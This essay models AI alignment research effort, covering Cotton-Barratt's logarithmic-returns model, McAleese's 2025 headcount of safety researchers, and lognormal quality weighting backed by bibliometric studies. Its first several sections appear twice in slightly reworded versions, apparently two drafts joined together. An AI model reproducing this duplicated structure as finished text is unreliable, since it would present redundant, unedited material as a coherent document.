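# Measuring alignment research effort when researchers differ widely in productivity

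## How effort models count alignment research

AI alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue the goals that their developers and users intend, including systems far more capable than today's. It is part of AI safety, a wider field that also covers misuse, security and testing models for dangerous abilities. People who fund alignment research or are considering doing it want to know how much of it the world needs and what one more researcher would add. Some of them have built simple mathematical models that estimate the chance that the research succeeds from the amount of effort put into it.

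These models usually measure effort in people or money. The common unit is headcount (N), the number of full-time-equivalent (FTE) researchers, so two people who each work half-time on alignment count as one. Headcount is easy to understand and fairly easy to collect, but two fields with N = 600 can differ greatly in what they produce. A few dozen unusually productive people may do much of the work in one field, while the other has nobody like them.

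Quality-weighted effort (Q) is meant to tell the two fields apart. It multiplies each person's time by their quality (q), which is their contribution per year relative to a stated average of 1, so a researcher with q = 3 counts as three average researchers. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, has a unit of this kind, the quality-adjusted research year, but most reasoning about the size of the field still starts from N.

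### A problem of unknown difficulty

Owen Cotton-Barratt's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, published by the Global Priorities Project in 2014, presents a basic model for setting priorities among research problems. The model covers problems that need to be solved only once and whose difficulty is unknown even to within an order of magnitude. His examples include an economical fusion reactor, the Goldbach conjecture and, closer to alignment, a concrete description of human values.

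Each such problem has a difficulty D. Once people have spent D units of resources they have the whole solution, and until then they have nothing. Since nobody knows D, it needs a probability distribution. Cotton-Barratt's rough test for real ignorance is that no range from X to 10X should hold more than 30% of the probability. A distribution that passes has to be wide, and the simplest candidate is flat on a logarithmic scale: pick a lowest plausible difficulty x and a highest plausible difficulty y, and treat every doubling between them as equally likely to contain D. (Passing the 30% test then requires y to be a little over 2,000 times x.)

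If z is the total amount of resources spent so far, the chance of having succeeded is the fraction of the logarithmic range that z has covered:

chance of success by z = ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The derivative of this expression gives the extra chance from one more unit of resources:

marginal chance at z = 1 / (z ln(y/x))

Suppose, for illustration, that a problem might take anything from 100 to 1,000,000 researcher-years. Then ln(y/x) is ln(10,000), or 9.21. A thousand researcher-years give a 25% chance of success and 500 give 17%, so half the effort gives about 70% of the chance. Returns are logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of total effort adds the same amount to the chance of success. Here that amount is ln(2)/9.21, or 7.5 percentage points, whether effort rises from 100 to 200 researcher-years or from 500,000 to 1,000,000. A single researcher-year adds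 about 0.011 percentage points when z is 1,000, and a tenth of that when z is 10,000.

The variable z is the running total of researcher-years since work on the problem began, not the present size of the field. If the staff doubles, z takes quite a long time to double.

The lack of a solution so far is also informative. If people have spent z and would have recognised a solution, D must be larger than z, so the part of the range below z drops out and the marginal chance becomes 1 / (z ln(y/z)). At 1,000 researcher-years, that raises the figure from 0.011 to 0.014 percentage points. Failure makes the next unit more promising because the model treats a solution somewhere below y as certain, so ruling out the values below z makes each remaining value more likely. Someone who thinks the problem may be impossible should multiply the marginal chance by the probability that it isn't, as Cotton-Barratt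 told a reader.

Cotton-Barratt offered the flat distribution as a local approximation, since no distribution can be flat everywhere on a logarithmic scale, and he gave cases where it fails. If the solution includes a routine part that will certainly take 1,000 units of effort, no probability lies below 1,000 and a good deal may lie just above it. If a slow, reliable method would take 100,000 units, there will be a spike there instead. We may also be able to see that a solution is not close, in which case the next unit of effort has almost no chance of succeeding. He got much the same shape by assuming complete ignorance of scale, which leads to a Pareto distribution. Its marginal chance of success after z units without success is α/z for some constant α. Both approaches give a factor of 1/z, but the first expresses the problem's hardness through an upper bound on difficulty and the second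 through α. The upper bound is probably easier to have an opinion about.

All of this applies to a single problem, but alignment may well be many problems. Cotton-Barratt later argued that a whole field of dissimilar problems will also show roughly logarithmic returns, as the philosopher Nicholas Rescher had claimed for science in 1978. Cotton-Barratt expected the rule to hold best in the middle of a field's life, with higher returns near the start and lower ones near the end. Alignment research is young, so the rule may fit it less well.

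It is also unclear what counts as a unit of resources. Cotton-Barratt noted that "resources are not all homogenous", but called a fixed difficulty a reasonable simplification and expected that a fuller treatment would not change the estimates by much. He was probably right about the total chance of success. If a field is twice as productive as its headcount suggests, and the bounds on D stay the same, its z is half what it should be. In the illustration above, that lowers the estimated chance by 7.5 percentage points, which is small next to the uncertainty about x and y.

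The simplification is much less safe for comparisons between people. If z is measured in quality-weighted units, a researcher of quality q adds q / (z ln(y/x)) per year. If everyone who ever worked on the problem was twice as good as supposed, q and z both double and the answer stays the same. If one researcher is twice as good as the rest, only q doubles, and so does that person's contribution. A newcomer's marginal contribution therefore depends on their quality relative to the average quality of the effort already in z, a ratio that a headcount sets to 1 for everybody.

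### Whom the headcounts include

People now tend to take N from Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*. McAleese estimated that about 600 FTEs worked on technical AI safety in September 2025 and about 500 on non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy. For 2022, he had estimated 300 and 100.

The technical figure is the sum of estimated FTEs across a list of organisations. McAleese found 70 organisations with 629 FTEs; removing three that had closed leaves 67 organisations and 604 FTEs. For each organisation, he looked at its team page, LinkedIn and its publications, then made what he called an intuitive guess of its FTEs. The largest entries are the UK's AI Security Institute with 50, Anthropic with 40, the evaluation group METR with 31, and Google DeepMind and Apart Research with 30 each. The last two show the problem with N, which gives them equal weight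 even though Google DeepMind is a frontier AI company, Apart Research is a non-profit known for its research hackathons, and it is doubtful that they contribute the same amount.

The list covers AI safety as a whole, including several organisations that work on security, evaluations or forecasting, so "alignment researcher" describes the people on it only loosely. It mostly omits researchers who do safety work at institutions that don't describe themselves as safety organisations, and staff at AI companies who work on safety only some of the time. McAleese acknowledged that the second group could be large. He based his figures for the big companies on research agendas and publications, and one commenter thought that Google DeepMind's safety team already had more than 40 people.

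Another commenter noticed that McAleese's figures for past years keep going up. The estimate of technical researchers in 2016 rose from fewer than 50 in the 2022 version to more than 100 in the 2025 version. The commenter reasoned that if each revision adds people who had been there all along, the present figure could be 50–100% too low, which would put the real total between 900 and 1,200. That's a rough inference, and McAleese had a partly different explanation. The new version includes more organisations, but it also assumes each organisation has had its 2025 size since its founding, so it counts 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010, the year the company started. The older version assumed each organisation started with one FTE and grew linearly.

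The same assumption affects the growth rate. McAleese fitted an exponential curve to the technical FTEs and got growth of 21% a year, with 24% for the number of organisations. Counts that are too high in the early years make the curve too flat, so 21% is more likely to underestimate past growth than to overestimate it. The rise from 300 in 2022 to 604 in 2025 is 26% a year, though some of it comes from listing more organisations. No later count of the same scope seems to have appeared, but at 21% a year the field would have had about 730 technical FTEs by autumn 2026.

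For the model we need z, and the list can supply a rough value. Multiplying each technical organisation's size by the number of years it had existed gives about 2,900 researcher-years up to 2025. A field that has always grown by 21% a year and now has 600 people has built up 600/ln(1.21), or about 3,100. Call it 3,000. (The first of these figures inherits the inflated early years, and both leave out anyone whom the list misses.)

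With the illustrative upper bound of a million researcher-years, and no solution so far, another year of work by 600 people takes z from 3,000 to 3,600 and has a 3.1% chance of success. If the list has always missed half the field, the real numbers are 1,200 people and 6,000 past researcher-years, and the chance is 3.6%. The two results are close because doubling every number in the field's history leaves its proportional growth unchanged. If the field instead doubled to 1,200 people for that one year while the past stayed as it was, z would reach 4,200 and the chance would be 5.8%.

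### Doublings of quality-adjusted effort

A comment on a 2022 Effective Altruism Forum post had already proposed including quality in such a model. The post estimated the value of a career in AI safety by dividing a 10% chance that alignment researchers avert a disaster by the expected number of researchers. The commenter objected that this gives the average contribution rather than the marginal one, which was the quantity in question, because 500 people would have well over half the chance of success that 1,000 would. The commenter suggested spreading one's credence over doublings of "cumulative quality-adjusted efforts", with each doubling cutting the remaining risk by some percentage, such as 5–10%.

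This is close to Cotton-Barratt's model. They differ because a fixed percentage cut in the remaining risk removes a smaller absolute amount each time, but the difference is slight over one or two doublings. The 5–10% would also have implications for D, because after z units without success, the flat distribution gives a chance of ln(2)/ln(y/z) that the next doubling solves the problem. A 10% chance requires y to be 2^10 times z, or about 3 million researcher-years if z is 3,000. A 5% chance requires y to be 2^20 times z, or about 3 billion researcher-years, which is roughly a year's work by everyone on Earth who has a job.

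Hardly anybody can mean that literally, but more sensible assumptions give the same 5%. If y is a million researcher-years and research can solve the problem at all, the next doubling has a 12% chance of solving it. A 42% probability that research can solve it lowers that chance to 5%. Anybody who picks a figure per doubling is making a judgement of this sort, even if implicitly. Neither the 5% nor the 10% is based on measurements.

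Another commenter doubted that anyone could write down the function that relates talent to results. It might have bends, or stretches where returns increase, and only people close to the research could know. This seems a fair objection to taking any single curve literally.

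## How effort models count alignment research

AI alignment research aims to make AI systems, including ones far more capable than today's, pursue the goals that their developers and users intend. It is part of AI safety, which also covers misuse, security and testing models for dangerous abilities. People who fund alignment research, or are considering doing it, want to know how much of it the world needs and what one more researcher would add. Some of them have built simple mathematical models that estimate the chance that the research succeeds from the amount of effort put into it.

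Effort models usually measure effort in people or money. The common unit is headcount (N), the number of researchers in full-time equivalents (FTEs), so two people who each spend half their week on the subject count as one. Headcount is easy to understand and fairly easy to collect, but two fields with N = 600 can differ greatly in what they produce. For example, one may have a few dozen unusually productive people who do much of the work, while the other has none.

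Quality-weighted effort (Q) is meant to distinguish the two fields. It multiplies each person's time by their quality (q), which is their contribution per year relative to a stated average of 1. Someone with q = 3 therefore counts as three average researchers. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, has a unit of this kind, the quality-adjusted research year, but most reasoning about the size of the field still starts from N.

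### A problem of unknown difficulty

Owen Cotton-Barratt gave a talk in Oxford in July 2014 on prioritising research problems, and wrote up the basic model that year in the Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*. The model covers problems that need solving only once and whose difficulty nobody can estimate even to within an order of magnitude. His examples include an economical fusion reactor, the Goldbach conjecture and, closer to alignment, a concrete description of human values.

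Each such problem has a difficulty D. Once people have spent D units of resources they have the whole solution, and until then they have nothing. Since nobody knows D, it needs a probability distribution. Cotton-Barratt's rough test for real ignorance is that no range from X to 10X should hold more than 30% of the probability. A distribution that passes has to be wide, and the simplest candidate is flat on a logarithmic scale: pick a lowest plausible difficulty x and a highest plausible difficulty y, and treat every doubling between them as equally likely to contain D. (Passing the 30% test then requires y to be a little over 2,000 times x.)

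If z is the total amount of resources spent so far, the chance of having succeeded is the fraction of the logarithmic range that z has covered:

chance of success by z = ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The derivative of this expression gives the extra chance from one more unit of resources:

marginal chance at z = 1 / (z ln(y/x))

As an illustration, suppose a problem might take anywhere from x = 100 to y = 1,000,000 researcher-years, so that ln(y/x) is ln(10,000), or 9.21. A thousand researcher-years then give a 25% chance of success and 500 give 17%, so half the effort gives about 70% of the chance. Returns are "logarithmic" because each doubling of total effort adds the same amount to the chance of success. Here that amount is ln(2)/9.21, or 7.5 percentage points, whether effort doubles from 100 to 200 or from 500,000 to 1,000,000. A single researcher-year adds about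 0.011 percentage points when total effort z is 1,000, and a tenth of that when z is 10,000.

The variable z is the total number of researcher-years spent on the problem since work on it began, not the current size of the field. Doubling the staff therefore does not double z until much later.

The lack of a solution so far is also evidence about D. If people have spent z and would have recognised a solution, D must be larger than z, so the part of the range below z drops out and the marginal chance becomes 1 / (z ln(y/z)). At 1,000 researcher-years, that raises the figure from 0.011 to 0.014 percentage points. Failure makes the next unit more promising because the model assumes there is a solution somewhere below y, and failure narrows the range where it could be. In reply to a reader, Cotton-Barratt said that someone who thinks the problem may be impossible should multiply by the probability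 that it isn't.

Cotton-Barratt offered the flat distribution as a local approximation, since no distribution can be flat everywhere on a logarithmic scale, and he gave cases where it fails. If the solution includes a routine part that will certainly take 1,000 units of effort, there is no probability below 1,000 and there may be a concentration just above it. If a slow, reliable method would take 100,000 units, the distribution will have a spike there instead. Researchers may also be able to see that a solution is not close, in which case the next unit of effort has almost no chance of succeeding. He got much the same shape by assuming complete ignorance of scale, which leads to a Pareto distribution. Its marginal chance of success after z units without success is α/z for some constant α. Both models have the 1/z factor, but the flat distribution expresses the problem's difficulty through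 an upper bound and the Pareto distribution does so through α. It is probably easier to form an opinion about the upper bound than about α.

These models describe work on a single problem, but alignment may well be many problems. In a later article, Cotton-Barratt argued that a whole field of dissimilar problems will also show roughly logarithmic returns, as Nicholas Rescher had claimed for science in 1978. Cotton-Barratt expected the rule to hold best in the middle of a field's life, with returns perhaps higher near the start and lower near the end. Alignment research is young, so the rule may fit it less well.

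The models also need to define a unit of resources, and the Global Priorities Project article notes that "resources are not all homogenous". Cotton-Barratt still thought a fixed difficulty was a reasonable simplification, and expected that a fuller treatment would not change the estimates by much. He was probably right about the total chance of success. If a field is twice as productive as its headcount suggests, and the bounds on D stay the same, its z is one doubling too low. In the illustration above, that lowers the estimated chance of success by 7.5 percentage points, which is small compared with the uncertainty about x and y.

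The simplification is much less safe for comparisons between people. If z is measured in quality-weighted units, a researcher of quality q adds q / (z ln(y/x)) per year. If everyone who ever worked on the problem was twice as good as supposed, q and z both double and the result stays the same, but if one researcher is twice as good as the rest, only q doubles, which doubles that person's contribution. A newcomer's marginal contribution therefore depends on their quality relative to the average quality of the effort already in z. Measuring effort by headcount sets that ratio to 1 for everyone.

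### Whom the headcounts include

Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) gives a recent figure for N. McAleese estimated that about 600 FTEs worked on technical AI safety in September 2025 and about 500 on non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy. His estimates for 2022 had been 300 and 100.

The technical figure is a sum over a list of organisations. McAleese found 70 organisations with 629 FTEs; removing three that had closed leaves 67 organisations and 604 FTEs. He estimated each organisation's FTEs by looking at its team page, LinkedIn and its publications, then making what he called an intuitive guess. The largest entries are the UK's AI Security Institute with 50, Anthropic with 40, the evaluation group METR with 31, and Google DeepMind and Apart Research with 30 each. Using N to measure research effort therefore treats Google DeepMind, a frontier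 AI company, and Apart Research, a non-profit known for its research hackathons, as contributing exactly the same amount, which is doubtful.

The list covers technical AI safety as a whole, including several organisations that work on security, evaluations or forecasting, so "alignment researcher" describes the people on it only loosely. It mostly omits researchers who do safety work at institutions that don't describe themselves as safety organisations, and staff at AI companies who work on safety only some of the time. McAleese acknowledged that there could be many such company staff. For the big companies he relied on research agendas and publications, and one commenter thought that Google DeepMind's safety team already had more than 40 people.

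Another commenter noticed that McAleese's figures for past years keep going up. The 2022 version estimated fewer than 50 technical researchers in 2016, while the 2025 version estimated more than 100 for the same year. The commenter reasoned that if each revision finds researchers the earlier ones missed, the present figure could be 50–100% too low, and the real total would be between 900 and 1,200. That's a rough inference, and McAleese had a partly different explanation. The 2025 version includes more organisations, but it also applies each organisation's 2025 size to every year since its founding, so Google DeepMind, founded in 2010, is counted as having 30 safety researchers that year. The 2022 version started each organisation at one FTE and increased its size linearly.

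The same assumption affects the growth rate. McAleese fitted exponential curves and found that technical FTEs grew 21% a year and the number of organisations grew 24%. Early counts that are too high make the curve too flat, so 21% is more likely to underestimate past growth than overestimate it. The rise from 300 in 2022 to 604 in 2025 is 26% a year, though some of it comes from listing more organisations. There seems to be no later count of the same scope. At 21% a year, the field would have had about 730 technical FTEs by the autumn of 2026.

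The model needs a value for z, and the list can supply a rough one. Multiplying each technical organisation's size by the number of years it had existed gives about 2,900 researcher-years up to 2025. A field that has always grown by 21% a year and now has 600 people has built up 600/ln(1.21), or about 3,100. Call it 3,000. (The 2,900 inherits the inflated early years, and both figures leave out anyone whom the list misses.)

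With the illustrative upper bound of a million researcher-years, and no solution so far, another year of work by 600 people raises z from 3,000 to 3,600 and has a 3.1% chance of success. If the list has always missed half the field, so that the real numbers are 1,200 people and 6,000 researcher-years, the chance rises only to 3.6%. Proportional growth matters more than the absolute numbers. If the field doubled to 1,200 people for that one year while the past stayed the same, z would reach 4,200 and the chance would be 5.8%.

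### Doublings of quality-adjusted effort

The idea of including quality in such a model has been around for a while. A 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum estimated the value of a career in AI safety by dividing a 10% chance that alignment researchers avert a disaster by the expected number of researchers. A commenter objected that this gives the average contribution when the question is about the marginal one, because 500 people would have well over half the chance that 1,000 would. The commenter suggested spreading one's credence over doublings of "cumulative quality-adjusted efforts", with each doubling cutting the risk by some percentage, such as 5–10%.

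This is close to Cotton-Barratt's model. A fixed percentage cut in the remaining risk removes a smaller absolute amount with each doubling, but the difference is slight over one or two doublings. If D has the flat distribution, the chance that the next doubling solves the problem after z units without success is ln(2)/ln(y/z). For that chance to be 10%, the top of the 5–10% range, y has to be 2^10 times z, or about 3 million researcher-years if z is 3,000. For it to be 5%, y has to be 2^20 times z, or about 3 billion researcher-years, which is roughly as much work as all the world's employed people do in a year.

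Hardly anyone can mean that literally, but there is a more sensible way to get the same 5%. If y is a million researcher-years, the next doubling has a 12% chance of solving the problem, provided research can solve it at all. Multiplying this by a 42% probability that research can solve it gives 5%. Anyone who picks a figure per doubling is making a similar judgement, even if they don't spell it out, and neither the 5% nor the 10% is based on measurements.

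Another commenter doubted that anyone could write down the function that relates talent to results. It might have odd bends or stretches of increasing returns, and only people close to the research could know. This is a fair objection to reading precise values off any curve, but it applies equally to curves drawn against N, so it is no reason to prefer a headcount.

### Describing inequality with a lognormal distribution

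The 2022 comment did not include a method for making the adjustment. Any method must describe how quality varies between researchers. The lognormal distribution, a skewed distribution whose logarithm follows the normal bell curve, is a convenient choice. It tends to arise when many separate factors multiply together. Once average quality is fixed at 1, the only remaining parameter is the log-spread (σ), which is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of quality. A larger σ means more inequality. A researcher one standard deviation above the median on the log scale is e^σ times as productive as the median researcher, or 1.6, 2.7 and 4.5 times for σ = 0.5, 1 and 1.5.

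Two formulas do most of the work. The long upper tail pulls the mean above the median, and the ratio between them is

median / mean = exp(−σ²/2)

Since the mean is 1, this is also the quality of the median researcher. The other formula gives the share of total output that comes from the most productive fraction p of researchers:

share of the top p = Φ(σ − k)

Here Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, and k is the point that a fraction p of a standard bell curve lies above (1.28 for the top 10%). Weighting people by their quality moves the bell curve of log-quality up by σ standard deviations without changing its shape, so a cut-off that was k standard deviations above the centre is now only k − σ above it. With σ = 1, the top 10% account for Φ(1 − 1.28) = Φ(−0.28), or 39% of the total.

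| σ | Median / mean | Share of top 1% | Share of top 10% | Share of top half | 90th percentile / 10th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 3% | 22% | 69% | 3.6 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 9% | 39% | 84% | 13 |
| 1.5 | 0.32 | 20% | 59% | 93% | 47 |

At σ = 0.5, a headcount is accurate enough for most purposes. At σ = 1.5, the distribution is heavy-tailed, so a few researchers do much of the total work and the median researcher does about a third as much as the average.

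### A field of 600

The running example is a field of 600 technical researchers with σ = 1 and an average quality of 1. The value of σ is a placeholder from the middle of the table. Adding up the individual qualities gives Q = 600 per year, which equals N because the average is 1. If the average was also 1 in the past, the accumulated 3,000 researcher-years are also 3,000 quality-weighted years.

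Productivity is less even within the field. The median researcher has a quality of 0.61, and about 415 of the 600 researchers are below average. The 60 most productive do the work of 233 average researchers, and the top six alone do the work of 55. The least productive 300 do the work of 95. The best researcher would typically have a quality of about 13.

Despite this inequality, two fields of 600 people drawn at random from the same distribution would have similar totals, because chance mostly evens out over so many people. If the distribution were lognormal with σ = 1, the standard deviation of a field's total would be about 5% of the mean; with σ = 1.5 it would be 12%. A big gap between fields of equal size requires something that sorts people by quality, such as one field recruiting from the top of the distribution and the other missing it. A field of 600 people who all matched the running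 example's median would have Q = 364.

The same thing happens on a smaller scale when researchers leave. If 60 people leave the field of 600, N falls to 540 whoever they are. Q falls to about 540 if the 60 are random, to 593 if they are the least productive, and to 367 if they are the most productive.

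## Estimating how unequal research output is

The running example's σ = 1 was a placeholder. We can estimate σ using bibliometrics, the statistical study of publications, because people have been counting scientists' papers for about a hundred years. Paper counts are only a stand-in for quality, but they show how much researchers in the same line of work can differ.

### Lotka's chemists

The best-known early count is Alfred Lotka's, from 1926. *Lotka's Inverse Square Law of Scientific Productivity* (Bensman and Smolinsky, 2016) reconstructs his method. Lotka took the names beginning with A or B in the index of *Chemical Abstracts* for 1907–1916 and counted each author's entries. He found 6,891 authors with 22,934 papers. Of the authors, 3,991 (57.9%) had one paper, while the Swiss biochemist Emil Abderhalden had 346. Lotka then did the same for 1,325 names in a history of physics that listed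 only outstanding contributions, which gave him some check on quality as well as volume.

Both counts roughly followed what is now called Lotka's law, in which the number of authors with n papers is proportional to 1/n². A quarter as many authors have two papers as have one, and a ninth as many have three. The series 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ... adds up to π²/6, so about 61% of authors should have exactly one paper. This distribution is a power law, meaning that frequency falls as a fixed power of size. Lotka's fitted exponents were 1.89 for the chemists and 2.02 for the physicists.

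He got them by fitting a straight line to points on logarithmic axes, a method that statisticians now distrust. He also left out chemists with more than 30 papers and physicists with more than 17, a range where the numbers were small and erratic. Bensman and Smolinsky show that this removed 3,818 chemistry papers, a sixth of the total. Each of the missing chemists had at least 31 papers, so there were at most 123 of them, under 2% of the authors. Lotka reasonably worried about the largest counts because he credited joint papers to the senior author alone, so Abderhalden's 346 were not one man's work. Still, a fit that omits the most productive people is a poor way to estimate how much they produce. According to *How does prolific professors influence on the citation impact of their university*, most later studies have found smaller differences than Lotka's law predicts.

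### Shockley's multiplied factors

William Shockley, a co-inventor of the transistor, studied people with the same employer, whereas Lotka's authors had little in common except their subject. Shockley (1957) listed how many staff had zero, one, two or more publications in a given period, and concluded that output varies greatly between individuals in any large and reasonably homogeneous laboratory. His examples included Los Alamos and Brookhaven. Publication counts for the 88 research staff at Brookhaven followed a lognormal distribution, which Sornette and Zajdenweber contrast with Lotka's power law in *Economic returns of research*.

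Shockley's explanation was that publishing a paper takes several abilities whose effects multiply. A researcher has to think of a good problem, work on it effectively, recognise a worthwhile result, know when to stop and write it up, write adequately, make use of criticism, submit the paper, and persist with revisions. Someone who is 50% better than a colleague at all eight will publish about 26 times as much (1.5^8). The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, and a sum of many independent quantities tends towards a normal distribution, so output tends towards a lognormal distribution.

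We can also work backwards from σ to the spread each factor needs. If eight independent factors have equal spread, the log-spread of their product is √8 times the log-spread of each, so σ = 1 requires a log-spread of only 0.35 per factor. A person one standard deviation above the median on a factor is then about 42% ahead on it. A σ of 1 therefore doesn't require anyone to be extraordinary at any one thing. If people who are good at one step also tend to be good at the others, even smaller differences would produce the same σ.

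### Turning shares into σ

Most bibliometric studies report what share of the papers the most productive researchers wrote. For a lognormal, the previous section's formula for the share of the top fraction p rearranges to

σ = k + Φ⁻¹(share of the top p)

where k is again the point that a fraction p of a standard bell curve lies above, and Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion back into a number of standard deviations.

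*Productivity differences fields of learning, and Lotka's law* (Kyvik, 1989) reports that about 20% of tenured faculty at Norwegian universities produced half the output, and the more prolific half produced almost 85%. For the top 20%, k is 0.84 and Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, so σ = 0.84. For the top half, k is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.85) is 1.04, so σ = 1.04, or slightly less because the share is a little below 85%.

The two estimates of σ would be equal if the faculty's output were exactly lognormal. With σ = 0.84, the top half would have produced 80% of the output, and with σ = 1.04, the top 20% would have produced 58%. In fact, the bottom half produced less than the lower σ implies, and the top 20% produced less than the higher σ implies. People who published nothing may partly explain this.

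The same calculation works for Lotka's chemists. The 42.1% with more than one paper wrote 82.6% of the papers, which gives σ = 1.14. The most prolific chemists, at most 1.8% of the total, wrote the 16.6% of papers that Lotka left out, so σ is at least 1.13. The two figures are reassuringly close. For the physicists, at most 25 people account for 13.3% of the contributions, so σ is at least 0.96.

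Newer and much broader evidence comes from management research. Aguinis, O'Boyle and colleagues (2016), in *Cumulative Advantage*, assembled 229 datasets on about 625,000 people, including film directors, politicians, athletes and bank tellers. Fifty-four of the datasets cover researchers, one for each field, and count papers in the field's five leading journals between January 2000 and June 2009. They come with a mean and a standard deviation (SD), which for a lognormal are enough to calculate σ:

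σ = √ln(1 + (SD / mean)²)

Of the 54 fields, computer science and robotics are the closest to machine learning. The 3,597 computer scientists had a mean of 1.45 papers, an SD of 1.11 and a maximum of 19, so σ = 0.68. The 5,021 roboticists had a mean of 1.92, an SD of 2.17 and a maximum of 31, so σ = 0.91. Across all the fields, σ ranges from 0.55 in criminology to 1.23 in international relations, with a median of 0.85.

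A single very prolific author can change this method's estimate substantially. In demography, one author with 62 papers accounts for more than half of the variance among 737 people, and removing that author lowers σ from 1.22 to 0.97. The ranking of fields is therefore weak evidence of real differences between them. Kyvik found no essential differences in inequality between the natural sciences, medicine, the social sciences and the humanities.

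| Sample | Basis of the estimate | σ |
|---|---|---|
| Lotka's chemists | Authors with more than one paper | 1.14 |
| Lotka's chemists | Authors with more than 30 papers | at least 1.13 |
| Lotka's physicists | Authors with more than 17 contributions | at least 0.96 |
| Norwegian faculty (Kyvik) | Top 20% | 0.84 |
| Norwegian faculty (Kyvik) | Top half | 1.04 |
| Computer science (Aguinis and colleagues) | Mean and SD | 0.68 |
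| Robotics (Aguinis and colleagues) | Mean and SD | 0.91 |
| Median of 54 fields (Aguinis and colleagues) | Mean and SD | 0.85 |

The running example can keep σ = 1, which is well inside this range, though slightly high for computer science. Any value from 0.7 to 1.2 would be defensible. At σ = 0.7, the top 10% of researchers do 28% of the work and the median researcher has a quality of 0.78. At σ = 1.2, these figures are 47% and 0.49.

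### Power law or lognormal

All these values of σ assume a lognormal distribution, whereas Lotka proposed a power law. Bibliometricians have never settled which is better, mainly because the two look similar over the range where there is plenty of data.

On logarithmic axes a power law is a straight line and a lognormal is a curve that gets steadily steeper. The slope of the lognormal at output x is

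slope = −1 − ln(x / median) / σ²

With σ = 1, the slope is −1 at the median, −2 at 2.7 times the median and −3 at 7.4 times. Lotka's exponent of 2 matches this lognormal's slope at a moderately high output. The slope changes by 2.3/σ² over a tenfold range of output, so with σ = 1.5 it changes by only 1, and a wide enough lognormal is nearly straight on a log-log plot. Sornette and Zajdenweber mention an earlier proof by Montroll and Shlesinger that a lognormal with a large variance can look like a power law over quite a wide range.

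It takes a lot of data to distinguish a lognormal tail from a power law. In a simulation in *Probability and expected frequency of breakthroughs*, Rodríguez Navarro and Brito (2018) generated citation counts for 150,000 imaginary papers from a lognormal distribution with σ = 1.1, took the top 1%, and fitted a power law to the part of this tail between 50 and 400 citations. The power law matched a large section of the 1,500 points and was clearly wrong only for the last 20. The top 1% of a field of 600 researchers is six people, far fewer than the 1,500 points in the simulation.

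The tests that people have run on real data mostly count against a pure power law:

- The physicist Zener (1970) plotted Lotka's data by the number of authors above each output. The points fell away rapidly from the straight line of a power law at high counts, so he tried a lognormal.
- Perc (2010), in *Zipf's law and log-normal distributions in measures of scientific output across fields*, studied 8,359 Slovenian researchers. Their citation indexes were mostly lognormal, though exponential at one institute and in chemistry.
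- Delabays and Tyloo (2022), in *Heavy-Tailed Distribution of the Number of Papers within Scientific Journals*, counted papers per author in 14 journals. A power law failed in every one, usually because the real tail was lighter. They put this down to the finite length of careers.
- In the data of Aguinis and colleagues, a power law fails at the 5% level in 25 of the 54 research fields, even though the test covers only the part of each distribution where the power law fits best.

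Aguinis and colleagues describe productivity as following power laws, which they attribute to cumulative advantage, where early success brings more chances to succeed. But they use "power law" loosely, for any distribution in which a small elite dominates and most people are far below the mean. Fourteen of their research fields, including computer science, have an estimated exponent of exactly 3.50, which looks like the upper limit of the fitting procedure. If so, the true tails may be lighter than the exponents suggest.

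None of this proves that research output is lognormal. Delabays and Tyloo also tried a lognormal but rejected it because it was far from matching their data, and none of the distributions they tested adequately fitted nine of the 14 journals. Counts within a single journal are an unusual case, though, since most authors appear once or twice and publish the rest of their work elsewhere. *Not All Nonnormal Distributions Are Created Equal* (Joo, Aguinis and Bradley, 2017) distinguishes four families of distributions for individual output: pure power laws, lognormals, distributions with an exponential tail, and roughly symmetric ones. Researchers even disagree about citations to individual papers, which Perc fitted with a power law and Rodríguez Navarro and Brito treat as lognormal.

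The choice of shape makes little difference to most of the field. Suppose we fit both shapes to Kyvik's first figure, so that the top 20% of researchers produce exactly half of the output. The power law is then a Pareto distribution in which the top fraction p of researchers produces a share p^0.43 of the output.

| Group in a field of 600 | Lognormal, σ = 0.84 | Power law |
|---|---|---|
| Most productive researcher | 2% | 6% |
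| Top 6 | 7% | 14% |
| Top 60 | 33% | 37% |
| Top 120 | 50% | 50% |
| Top 300 | 80% | 74% |

Between the lognormal and the power law, the share of the top 60 differs by only four percentage points, and the median researcher's quality is 0.70 under the lognormal and 0.64 under the power law. The difference is a factor of two for the top six and more than three for the best researcher. The shape of the tail therefore matters when deciding how much to spend on recruiting one exceptional person, but it matters little when hiring near the middle. The lognormal also comes closer to Kyvik's other figure, that the top half produces almost 85% of output.

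A power law with a tail this heavy has infinite variance, so a field's total output is also less predictable than under a lognormal. The previous section's estimate that chance moves the output of a 600-person field by about 5% assumes a lognormal.

### Price's square-root law

The historian Derek de Solla Price described research output as much more unequal in his book *Little Science, Big Science* (1963). According to his square-root law, half of all papers come from a number of authors equal to the square root of the total. The square root of 600 is 24.5, so about 24 alignment researchers would do half of the field's work. Half the work takes about 95 people in the running example, with σ = 1, and about 120 with Kyvik's share.

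Lotka's inverse-square law gives roughly the same result as Price's law if its tail extends until only one author remains. In a field of N authors, about 0.61N/m have at least m papers, so only one has 0.61N or more. In a field of 600 authors, that person would have 365 papers, more than 90 times the average, compared with about 13 times the average for the best researcher in the running example. Among Lotka's 6,891 chemists, the top author would need about 4,200 papers, but the actual top author, Abderhalden, had 346.

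Lotka's own data are therefore a good test. The square root of 6,891 is 83, so 83 chemists should have written half of the papers. The chemists with more than 30 papers each wrote a sixth of the total, and there were at least 12 of them, since nobody wrote more than 346. The rest of the top 83, at most 71 people, wrote no more than 30 papers each. The top 83 therefore wrote at most 26% of the papers.

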